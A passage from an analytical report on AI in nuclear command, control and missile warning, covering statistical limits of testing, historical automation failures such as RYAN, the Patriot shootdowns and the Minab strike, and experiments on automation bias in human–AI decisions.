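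Neuman also wants a human in the loop, because AI depends on its data, which could be corrupted. But a person who cannot compare a hundred routes has no way to check whether the software chose well. Missile crews already check the message itself, so a routing error would be more likely to delay or lose an order than to create a false one.

At the same event, Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command suggested using AI to find trends in cybersecurity data and to predict faults before they interrupt service. Little is public about the Pentagon's existing work on NC3 cybersecurity. A common approach is to have a program learn normal network traffic patterns and flag departures from them. False alarms are a problem here too. On a network with a million connections a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 100 false alerts a day. There would probably be more during a war, when traffic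 is unusual and staff have the least time to investigate. If the program cut off suspicious links automatically, a mistake could break a connection that commanders needed.

General Cotton called for faster planning in 2024, saying that if a president wanted something done, he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than a couple of hours. That would save much more time than a faster missile classifier could, but at a different stage. After a missile warning, the president has time only to choose among existing plans. Faster planning would help more in a developing crisis or a limited war, when leaders might want an option that nobody had prepared.

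Cotton also said that Strategic Command was developing AI-enabled decision-support tools under human leadership. He called for research into cascading effects, unexpected behaviour and the indirect use of AI in nuclear decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. In the same article, Northrop manager Chris Adams says engineers have to replace NC3's many systems step by step, without leaving gaps between old and new, which is a practical reason for caution.

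| Application | Public status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| FORGE processing for the 11th Space Warning Squadron | In use since September 2025; its developer says it includes machine learning |
| FORGE for the 2nd Space Warning Squadron | In development; planned for early 2027 |
| Northrop's false-track filter | Developed and tried on archived tracks; use unconfirmed |
| Strategic Command's decision-support tools | In development, according to Cotton in 2024 |
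| Synthesis Engine | Bids requested in September 2026 |
| AI for routing messages and predicting faults in NC3 | Proposed by officers in 2025 |

### Programmes in other countries

Other nuclear powers publish much less than the United States. Public accounts of Russia's Perimeter describe fixed rules rather than machine learning. President Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build its warning network. No public account from Russia or China seems to describe machine learning in missile warning in as much detail as even the American press releases.

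AI for missile warning may be harder for China to test than for the United States. American engineers have more than fifty years of experience with infrared warning satellites. A country with a new network has far fewer recordings of launches, fires and reflections from its own sensors, so its engineers would have to rely more on simulation.

American allies receive missile warning from the United States. The Space Force unit that operates the early-warning satellites also serves international partners, and one of the American early-warning radars is at Fylingdales in Britain. Better American software would help these countries, but they could also receive its errors, as Canada and Britain did in 1979.

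### Forecasting a crisis weeks ahead

Missile-warning software can save time only within the half hour after a launch. Strategic warning, meaning signs that a crisis or attack may be coming, could give leaders days or months to contact a rival, postpone a missile test, explain a military exercise or make sure the president's advisers are easy to reach. Preventing even a few days of crisis could be valuable, since crises accounted for about half of the risk in the Barrett model.

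Forecasts of nuclear crises are hard to score because the crises are rare. At the Barrett model's most likely rate of one major crisis in 50 years, a program that predicted "no crisis" every month would be right in 599 months out of 600, but it would be useless. A program that caught 80% of crises and gave a false warning in only 5% of quiet months would give about 30 false warnings over those 50 years and probably one correct one.

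Such a program might still be worth having if leaders responded to its warnings with a phone call, but it would be dangerous if they raised the alert level of their nuclear forces each time. The rival might see the higher alert as preparation for an attack and raise its own, which the first country's program would count as further evidence of a crisis.

In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence services ran an operation called RYAN to look for signs of a surprise American nuclear attack, and used a computer model to weigh large numbers of indicators. Some officers abroad reported the signs Moscow had asked for even though they did not believe an attack was coming. A modern language model could process far more reports, but it would have the same problem if its sources wrote what they had learned their readers expected.

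Researchers can test AI forecasting on more common events, which produce enough outcomes to score. These tests show whether several programs are better than one, though not how well a program would predict a nuclear crisis. If three equally good forecasters made unrelated errors, averaging their forecasts would cut the variance of the error by 67%. At the correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found between models from three companies, the cut would be only 12% to 17%. An intelligence office that consulted all three models would gain little accuracy and might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

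### What testing can show

If a warning system runs for ten years without a serious false alarm, that record shows with 95% confidence only that its true rate of such alarms is below about 0.3 a year, or roughly one every three years.

The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. The upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/*T*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show a rate below one per century, engineers would need about 300 years without a false alarm. If one occurred during the test, they would need about 470 years in total.

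The same rule applies to missed launches. If a program detects all of *n* real launches, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*.

| Test with no failures | What it shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 years of operation | Fewer than about 0.3 false alarms a year |
| 56 years of replayed satellite data | Fewer than about one false alarm in 19 years |
| 300 years of operation | Fewer than about one false alarm a century |
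| 83 real launches | A miss rate below about 3.6% |
| 3,000 real launches | A miss rate below about 0.1% |

If the 100,000 tracks in Northrop's trial had the same mix as the Space Force's normal workload, only about 83 were real. Even if the filter kept all 83, it could still discard as many as one real missile in 28. If the trial included 10,000 real tracks and the filter kept them all, that upper limit would fall to 0.03%, but Sodders does not say how many tracks were real. At about five real events a month, the Space Force would need nearly 50 years to collect 3,000 new ones.

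Testing can quickly show that software saves crews work by removing false tracks, but it leaves the rare errors that could lead to war almost unmeasured. A month of normal operation supplies about 6,500 tracks, enough to estimate the filter's removal rate to within about one percentage point if the tracks are independent. Related tracks would widen that margin, but a short trial could still show whether the filter removes 70% or 80% of false tracks.

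Engineers can also replay old recordings, which would be the quickest way to obtain decades of data. They contain fires, reflections and faults that nobody would have thought to simulate. But the older satellites had different sensors, and many early recordings may no longer be usable. A replay is also a much weaker test if engineers used the same recordings to build the program, so they need to set some aside for testing the finished version.

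Simulation can produce scenarios missing from the archive, such as hundreds of missiles at once or an attack that has already destroyed some sensors. It can run thousands of such attacks in a day, but this satisfies the rule of three only for the simulated world. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's test office, shows how much simulations can differ from reality. It covers missile defence rather than nuclear warning, but the systems share satellites and radars. DOT&E has reported since 2021 that adversaries develop new missiles faster than testers can model them. Independent reviewers have not yet approved some of the models, and tests have included too few realistic countermeasures and large attacks. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Missile Defense Agency cut the funding for a simulation of the whole system, which DOT&E says is necessary to assess the system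 fully.

DOT&E's broader *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that simulation is necessary because the military cannot stage every kind of combat, but it requires testers to continually compare simulated results with physical tests. There is no physical test of a large nuclear attack. The closest substitutes are missile tests and regional wars, and DOT&E calls the agency's analysis of recent real attacks "highly valuable" for improving software. Those attacks show how sensors perform against many real missiles, but not how they would perform if a major power were also trying to disable the warning system.

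New software can also run in parallel with the old, receiving live data while crews continue to use the existing system and engineers record every disagreement between the two. This tests the program with current sensors at little risk. Engineers can tell sooner whether the new program is better by comparing both on the same events than by waiting for either to fail. The Space Force does something similar when it puts equipment through a trial period before accepting it, as Combat Forces Command did with a long-range radar in Alaska in December 2025. Collecting a year of data in parallel still takes a year, and running more copies of the program would not shorten that because they would all receive the same data.

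Frequent software updates make it harder to build a long track record. SciTec says it can now deliver improvements continuously, and Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who manages FORGE, told Sodders that it was hard to define when the system would be "done". Continuous updates let engineers fix problems quickly, but ten good years under older versions do not prove that the latest one is safe. Engineers can replay the archive after each change to catch errors in familiar situations, but this could miss new errors in unfamiliar ones.

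The rule of three does not account for deliberate deception, because it assumes that future conditions will resemble the test and that failures occur by chance. An adversary would look for conditions in which the software fails and try to create them at the worst time. Specialist teams can search for such weaknesses, but DOT&E found that nobody had rigorously tested the missile-defence system as a whole against cyberattack under realistic conditions. Fewer people may also be available to do this work. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports GAO's warning that changes at DOT&E make it more likely that weapons will enter service with undocumented shortcomings.

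Parallel running also doesn't show how crews would behave once they relied on the new software. During the trial they still make decisions with the old system, so they have no reason to trust the new one too much or to stop practising their own checks. DOT&E wants testers to measure, often through surveys, the workload, fatigue and frustration of people who use military AI. For missile warning, testers would also need to see whether crews notice when the software is wrong.

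## The record of automated aids in military operations

Real crises and wars show how people treat automated aids when errors can kill people. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer model to score the danger of an American attack. In 2003 US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2026 the United States used AI to select and process targets in its war with Iran. Only the Soviet model concerned nuclear attack, but the errors in the other two cases are easier to trace.

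### RYAN's indicators and its computer model

RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", began in 1981, when KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that the new US administration was preparing for nuclear war. Soviet leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack of June 1941 and wanted earlier warning of any future attack.

Intelligence officers abroad watched for physical signs of preparation. A 1984 KGB catalogue that survives in East German files lists 292 of them. Moscow told its London office to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and to find out whether blood banks were buying more blood and at what price, although British donors were not paid.

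*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a Soviet computer model with a database of about 40,000 weighted elements. These were based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. The model expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of US strength, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered the Soviet Union reasonably safe from a first strike at a score of 60 or above, but by 1984 the score was 45.

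That score measured whether an American president might expect to win a war, not whether anyone was preparing one. A slowing Soviet economy would have lowered it even in a month when NATO's forces stayed in their barracks. The model in effect gave Soviet leaders a base rate for judging every other warning, but they could not check whether that rate was right.

Historians disagree about how much harm RYAN did. Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky (1991) describe a vicious circle in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions*, in which Moscow requested alarming reports and then took them as confirmation of its fears. Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, saw the requests himself but not how the leadership used the replies. The Advisory Board also concluded that the Soviet fear was real. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles (2020) disputes that a NATO exercise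 called Able Archer brought the two sides close to war in late 1983. He argues that the KGB was still building RYAN at the time and that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was imminent. If Miles is right, RYAN can hardly have caused a panic that autumn, although it may still have deepened Soviet suspicion.

There is less evidence that RYAN relieved anyone's fear. Its reports from the later 1980s often recorded no preparations for a surprise attack, which could have been reassuring. But the best-known reassurance of 1983 came from Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, who later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war. He had access to NATO's plans, and more observations of outward signs such as lit windows could not have replaced that access.

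### Patriot in 2003

A Patriot battery uses radar to track aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies each track. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found several causes:

- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working, probably because of a power failure that the crew did not know about.
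- The battery's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, although Iraq's known threat was much narrower.
- The battery had no working voice or data link to its headquarters, so the crew could not compare their screen with a wider picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

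The crew believed the aircraft was a missile heading towards them. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The board found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Messmer cites the 2003 shootdowns as errors that happened with human operators in the loop, but in the second case the operators had less control than that phrase suggests. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and they fired because they were in automatic mode.

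A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had also engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had probably destroyed every one. Over the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of chances to make a mistake. Two fatal errors in millions of encounters is a rate of at most two in a million. Patriot still shot down two friendly aircraft while engaging nine enemy missiles, because it encountered friendly aircraft far more often.

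The task force noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation was suited to heavy missile attacks, which its crews were not facing. It recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and more data sharing between units. The British board wanted tighter classification criteria and changes to crew training and the rules for firing. Tighter criteria would have reduced the risk of a mistaken firing, but the crew would still have had only a minute to decide.

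Giving people more control does not always help. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

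### How much time Maven saves

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It identifies objects, suggests targets and weapons, and helps staff plan strikes. Anthropic's language model Claude summarises documents for it and, according to Air Force Times, also ranks targets and drafts legal justifications for strikes.

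Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Emelia Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an Army corps using Maven in exercises matched the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting staff with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This comparison does not show whether the targets were equally well chosen.

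In the war with Iran, O'Connor reports, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. These figures show the pace of the bombing but not how much of that pace was due to AI, because the United States had been compiling its list of Iranian targets for decades. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

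The evidence on errors is older and less favorable. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. A general called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

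Image recognition has improved a lot since then, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published newer figures for Maven. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts. He gave no error rates. But he said vendors had continually overpromised on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*. Classifying a missile plume is more like target recognition, whereas judging whether a rival is about to attack is more like intelligence analysis.

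### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base but had been a school for over a decade, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show it had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Video and missile fragments point to American Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate them. President Trump has said he does not think the United States was responsible.

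Casualty figures differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quotes Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, but the Associated Press reports that state media gave 168 as the total. The Airwars count has the firmest basis because it names the victims.

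The public has only officials' accounts of what went wrong inside the US military, and most of those officials are anonymous. Their accounts largely agree about the target data. A person familiar with the preliminary finding said in a KTNV report that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used coordinates based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. An analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Reviewers examined the building several times, but nobody updated the entry, according to The Decoder.

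Cohen's sources say that senior commanders also bypassed warnings that the intelligence was severely out of date. They did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If this is accurate, people overrode an automated check that had worked.

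Accounts differ on Maven's part in the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target list. In September, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike That Killed 123 Iranian* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly named reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. These accounts can be reconciled if people put the compound on the list years ago and Maven later recommended it from that list.

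凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press coverage, reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Some users may therefore have taken the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, although Palantir did not consider itself responsible for that check. Displaying the date of the latest image beside each target would not have required AI.

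AI might also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Human reviewers could have requested an image comparison in the day or two before the strike. It is unclear whether they did, and they had little reason to because they had only an outdated image.

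The Pentagon had still not published its findings by 26 November. Central Command received an initial report in April, according to Cohen, and restricted access to interviews that might have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. By early July, nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official told Cohen that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

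### From conventional war to nuclear warning

Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, treats Minab as a cautionary example for nuclear early warning because people relied on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The decisions in the Patriot shootdowns are a closer parallel to those in nuclear early warning.

| | Patriot crew, 2003 | Target reviewers, 2026 | Leaders facing a missile warning |
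|---|---|---|---|
| Time to check | about a minute | a day or two for a target already on the list | minutes |
| Experience of real cases | thousands of flights, nine missiles | 13,000 targets in a month | many missile launches, no nuclear attack |
| Cost of waiting, if the threat is real | the battery and its crew | usually a delayed strike | silo missiles, perhaps the leadership |
| Cost of acting, if it is not | an aircraft and its crew | the people in the building | possibly a nuclear war |

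*Time pressure.* An apparent incoming missile set the Patriot crew's deadline, and one would also set a president's deadline under launch on warning. In Minab the target was a fixed building, so the commanders set their own deadline. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or seven people working around the clock for a day. Air Force Times reports that Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties had shrunk from ten people to one. Faster software doesn't leave more time for checking if an organisation uses the time saved to take on more targets or cut staff.

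Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval means little if the person giving it has no time to consider the decision, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Messmer describes similar reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets, lacked the time to verify its recommendations.

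Militaries relied on old data before Maven. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that using outdated imagery was common, and that some target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were ten or twenty years old. Missile warning is less exposed to this problem because satellites and radars report what is happening now. But the software around these sensors depends on stored information, such as the infrared signatures of known missiles, the locations of bases and notices of planned launches. A classifier with an outdated library could mistake a new space rocket for a weapon. A president's briefing could also include an outdated fact, with no date attached, from an intelligence assessment written weeks before the crisis, much as the target list did.

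The Army taught Patriot crews to trust their system, and some Central Command staff believed Maven performed a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. American warning crews in 1979 and 1980 could check the direct sensor feeds, but the isolated Patriot battery had nothing to compare its screen with.

Conventional forces, unlike nuclear crews, can learn from thousands of real engagements, but they learn little unless someone studies the results. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", and that AI that merely copied existing tasks could speed up existing errors. Even quick feedback may not be enough. The Army had ten days after the Tornado was lost to prevent another shootdown, but failed to do so.

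A mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm than a Patriot crew's mistake, so leaders may be slower to believe a warning. People are also more likely to believe a warning that fits what they expect. A five-missile attack made no sense to Petrov in 1983, whereas a Patriot crew in Iraq expected to meet anti-radiation missiles. That difference would shrink in a severe crisis, when nuclear crews would also be expecting an attack.

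## Experiments on people working with automated advice

Having a person check a nuclear warning system makes it safer only if that person corrects more of the machine's errors than they introduce. Accidents such as the Patriot shootdowns reveal little about how often people correct or introduce errors, because investigators mostly study decisions that went wrong. In an experiment, researchers can give many people the same decision with correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, and count the errors.

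### Is a person with AI better than either alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

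The same team has since built a version of the analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). It covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and the pattern is the same. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because researchers had also tested the AI alone for only 171 of the 1,955 results. Results varied widely between experiments, and the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

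A person advised by a machine can make fewer mistakes than the person would alone, but more than the machine would alone. Suppose that in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions the person alone would make 100 mistakes and the machine 50. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in 5 cases, only the machine in 45, and only the person in 95. Suppose the person, after seeing the advice, corrects 20 of the machine's 45 mistakes but wrongly overrules it in 25 of the 95 cases. Together they make 55 mistakes: the 5 they share, the 25 machine mistakes left uncorrected, and the 25 wrong overrulings.

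If a person and an automated system rely on the same faulty data, they will more often be wrong together, so the person can correct fewer of the system's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how a person's errors and an AI's errors must be related for the pair to do better than either alone. On real forecasting questions, current models did not meet that condition, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

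In the 2024 analysis, a person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Pairs also did worse than their stronger member in decision tasks, such as judging whether an alarm is real, but better in creating content. If software becomes better than crews at recognising missile plumes, a crew member who overrules it will usually be wrong. Crews may still be better at judging whether a whole warning makes sense, because they can draw on evidence that the software lacks. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this does not establish that dividing the work caused the improvement.

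These averages count every mistake equally. A person working with a machine would still be safer than the machine alone, even if together they made slightly more mistakes, if the person reliably caught the few that could start a war.

### Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft test

The largest experiment on automation bias in a national-security task is by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. The test worked as follows:

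1. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and learned after each of five attempts whether they were right.
2. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.
3. After most answers they saw a recommendation, either from an AI algorithm or from a human analyst. The text described this adviser as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the recommendation was right.
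4. They could keep their answer or change it.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on AI varied with their background in it, which an index measured by how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. People at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for those with a little more background and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

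Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. They also paid more attention to whether the AI had been tested.

About half of the recommendations were right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. No military would keep a warning system that was wrong half the time, so the experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often a crew would accept a false alarm.

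### Cadets and serving soldiers

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with the 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the survey participants 9.0%.

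Those percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. In the researchers' statistical model, the chance of following wrong advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, which matters because cadets got 77% right in practice and the public 52%. Cadets relied nearly twice as much on advisers described as well tested as on those described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. The comparison cannot show that West Point's teaching about AI made the difference, partly because the cadets took the test three years after the public, when language models had become familiar.

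Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that distrust was far more common than over-trust. The counts are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. The 236 cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who was already right and kept that answer would count as having rejected the advice.

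*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of distrust. It studied 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The experiment measured approval, so it does not show which source led to better decisions.

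In a third military experiment, reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets twelve short films each. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot a person who might be holding a rifle or only a camera or phone. Some films had labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels significantly changed the share of correct decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, and the cadets could see the object themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

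A warning crew, by contrast, can detect a missile only through sensors and software, so it has less reason to ignore the software and fewer ways to check it.

Distrust would also have different effects in targeting and in missile warning. In a targeting decision, a person who doubts the machine usually holds fire. In missile warning, a crew that doubts an AI-generated alarm is less likely to set off a mistaken launch, but if it doubts an AI program's finding that an alarm is false, it may let a dangerous alarm continue. Distrust could therefore cancel the benefit of software built to dismiss false alarms.

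### A simulated nuclear warning

The experiment closest to this report's subject comes from an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*. In it, 113 people had to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike on North Korea. They worked through five crises, with 25 warning indicators and a limit of one minute and 45 seconds for each. Some also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised language model, but Tao had written or altered it.

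After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. The group sizes and launch counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total of 113.

| Group | Participants | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|---|
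| No AI advice | 34 | 3 (8.8%) |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 35 | 11 (31.4%) |
| AI that had made one obvious error | 44 | 4 (9.1%) |

Four good experiences more than tripled the launch rate. If a similar effect occurred in real crises, the added trust would cancel the benefit of cutting false alarms by 72%. But the result depends on eight extra launches in one scenario, and about two-thirds of the participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same bad advice from a human, so some of the effect may come from trust in any adviser with a good record.

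Real decision-makers might be more careful than Tao's participants because so much is at stake. But stress might also make them think less clearly, and they would trust a system that had worked for years far more than one that had been right four times.

Professional groups have also played simulated nuclear crises with AI, but without comparable measurements. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop whose participants included strategic analysts and former military advisers. Each group played the same crisis three times. The second round added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third also added automatic warnings about points where bias might affect the decision. Participants tended to accept AI output that supported their views and dismiss output that contradicted them. Confident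 speakers often influenced the outcome more than the data did. The rounds always came in the same order, so any improvement in the third might have come from practice instead of the warnings.

Selective trust would be especially harmful in a real crisis, because leaders who already expected an attack would believe software output that supported that expectation and discount output that indicated a false alarm.

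### Short deadlines and rare signals

People also rely more on a machine when they have less time, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Participants decided whether two faces belonged to the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% under low time pressure, 45% under medium and 44% under high. These drops did not differ significantly, and the system made only two errors at each level. The evidence is clearer that most people failed to correct the errors even when they had more time.

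In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants were right 90.4% of the time under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. A longer deadline would have improved their accuracy, whereas an automated aid lowered it slightly, from 88.3% to 86.3%.

People are also more likely to miss signals that are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* reports that people's detection rate dropped from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. People who almost never find a target come to expect none, and may answer "absent" too quickly. Experience does not remove the effect, which also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

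Real missile launches are rarer than that in the raw satellite data, at about one for every 1,200 false tracks. Software that removed 80% of the false tracks would raise the share of real ones about fivefold, which might help crews stay alert. But they would still never have seen a nuclear attack outside an exercise. Crews may also need to notice the software's errors, which become rarer as the software improves.

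Automation can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen. *Automation* compared how participants handled the same events with and without a decision aid. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and the comparison showed that the aid caused this, not general inattention. The aid modestly improved performance on the other events. Following a wrong prompt is called a commission error, and failing to act because no prompt came is called an omission error. Horowitz and Kahn's test could measure only commission errors. In missile warning, an omission error could mean missing a real attack that the software had filtered out.

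### How trust builds, breaks and wears away skill

People's trust in an automated aid depends largely on its record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. After a visible failure, people may distrust a system that is normally very reliable. Both findings fit Horowitz's expectation that militaries will trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it disappoints them.

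Loss of skill would take longer to develop, and there is less direct evidence of it in military decisions. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders develop judgement by using it and will lose it if they habitually defer to AI. Dobos and colleagues describe a similar concern about moral judgement, but could not test it because their experiment used single sessions. The skill most at risk in missile warning is probably comparing a display with the direct sensor feeds, which is how crews recognised that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. If software did that comparison every day, crews might rarely need to do it themselves until the software failed.

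### Remedies that researchers have tried

The West Point cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested, so trained users can make sensible use of information about reliability. A confidence score for each piece of advice is harder to use well. People rely less on advice with a low score, but they may reject right and wrong advice alike, with no overall gain.

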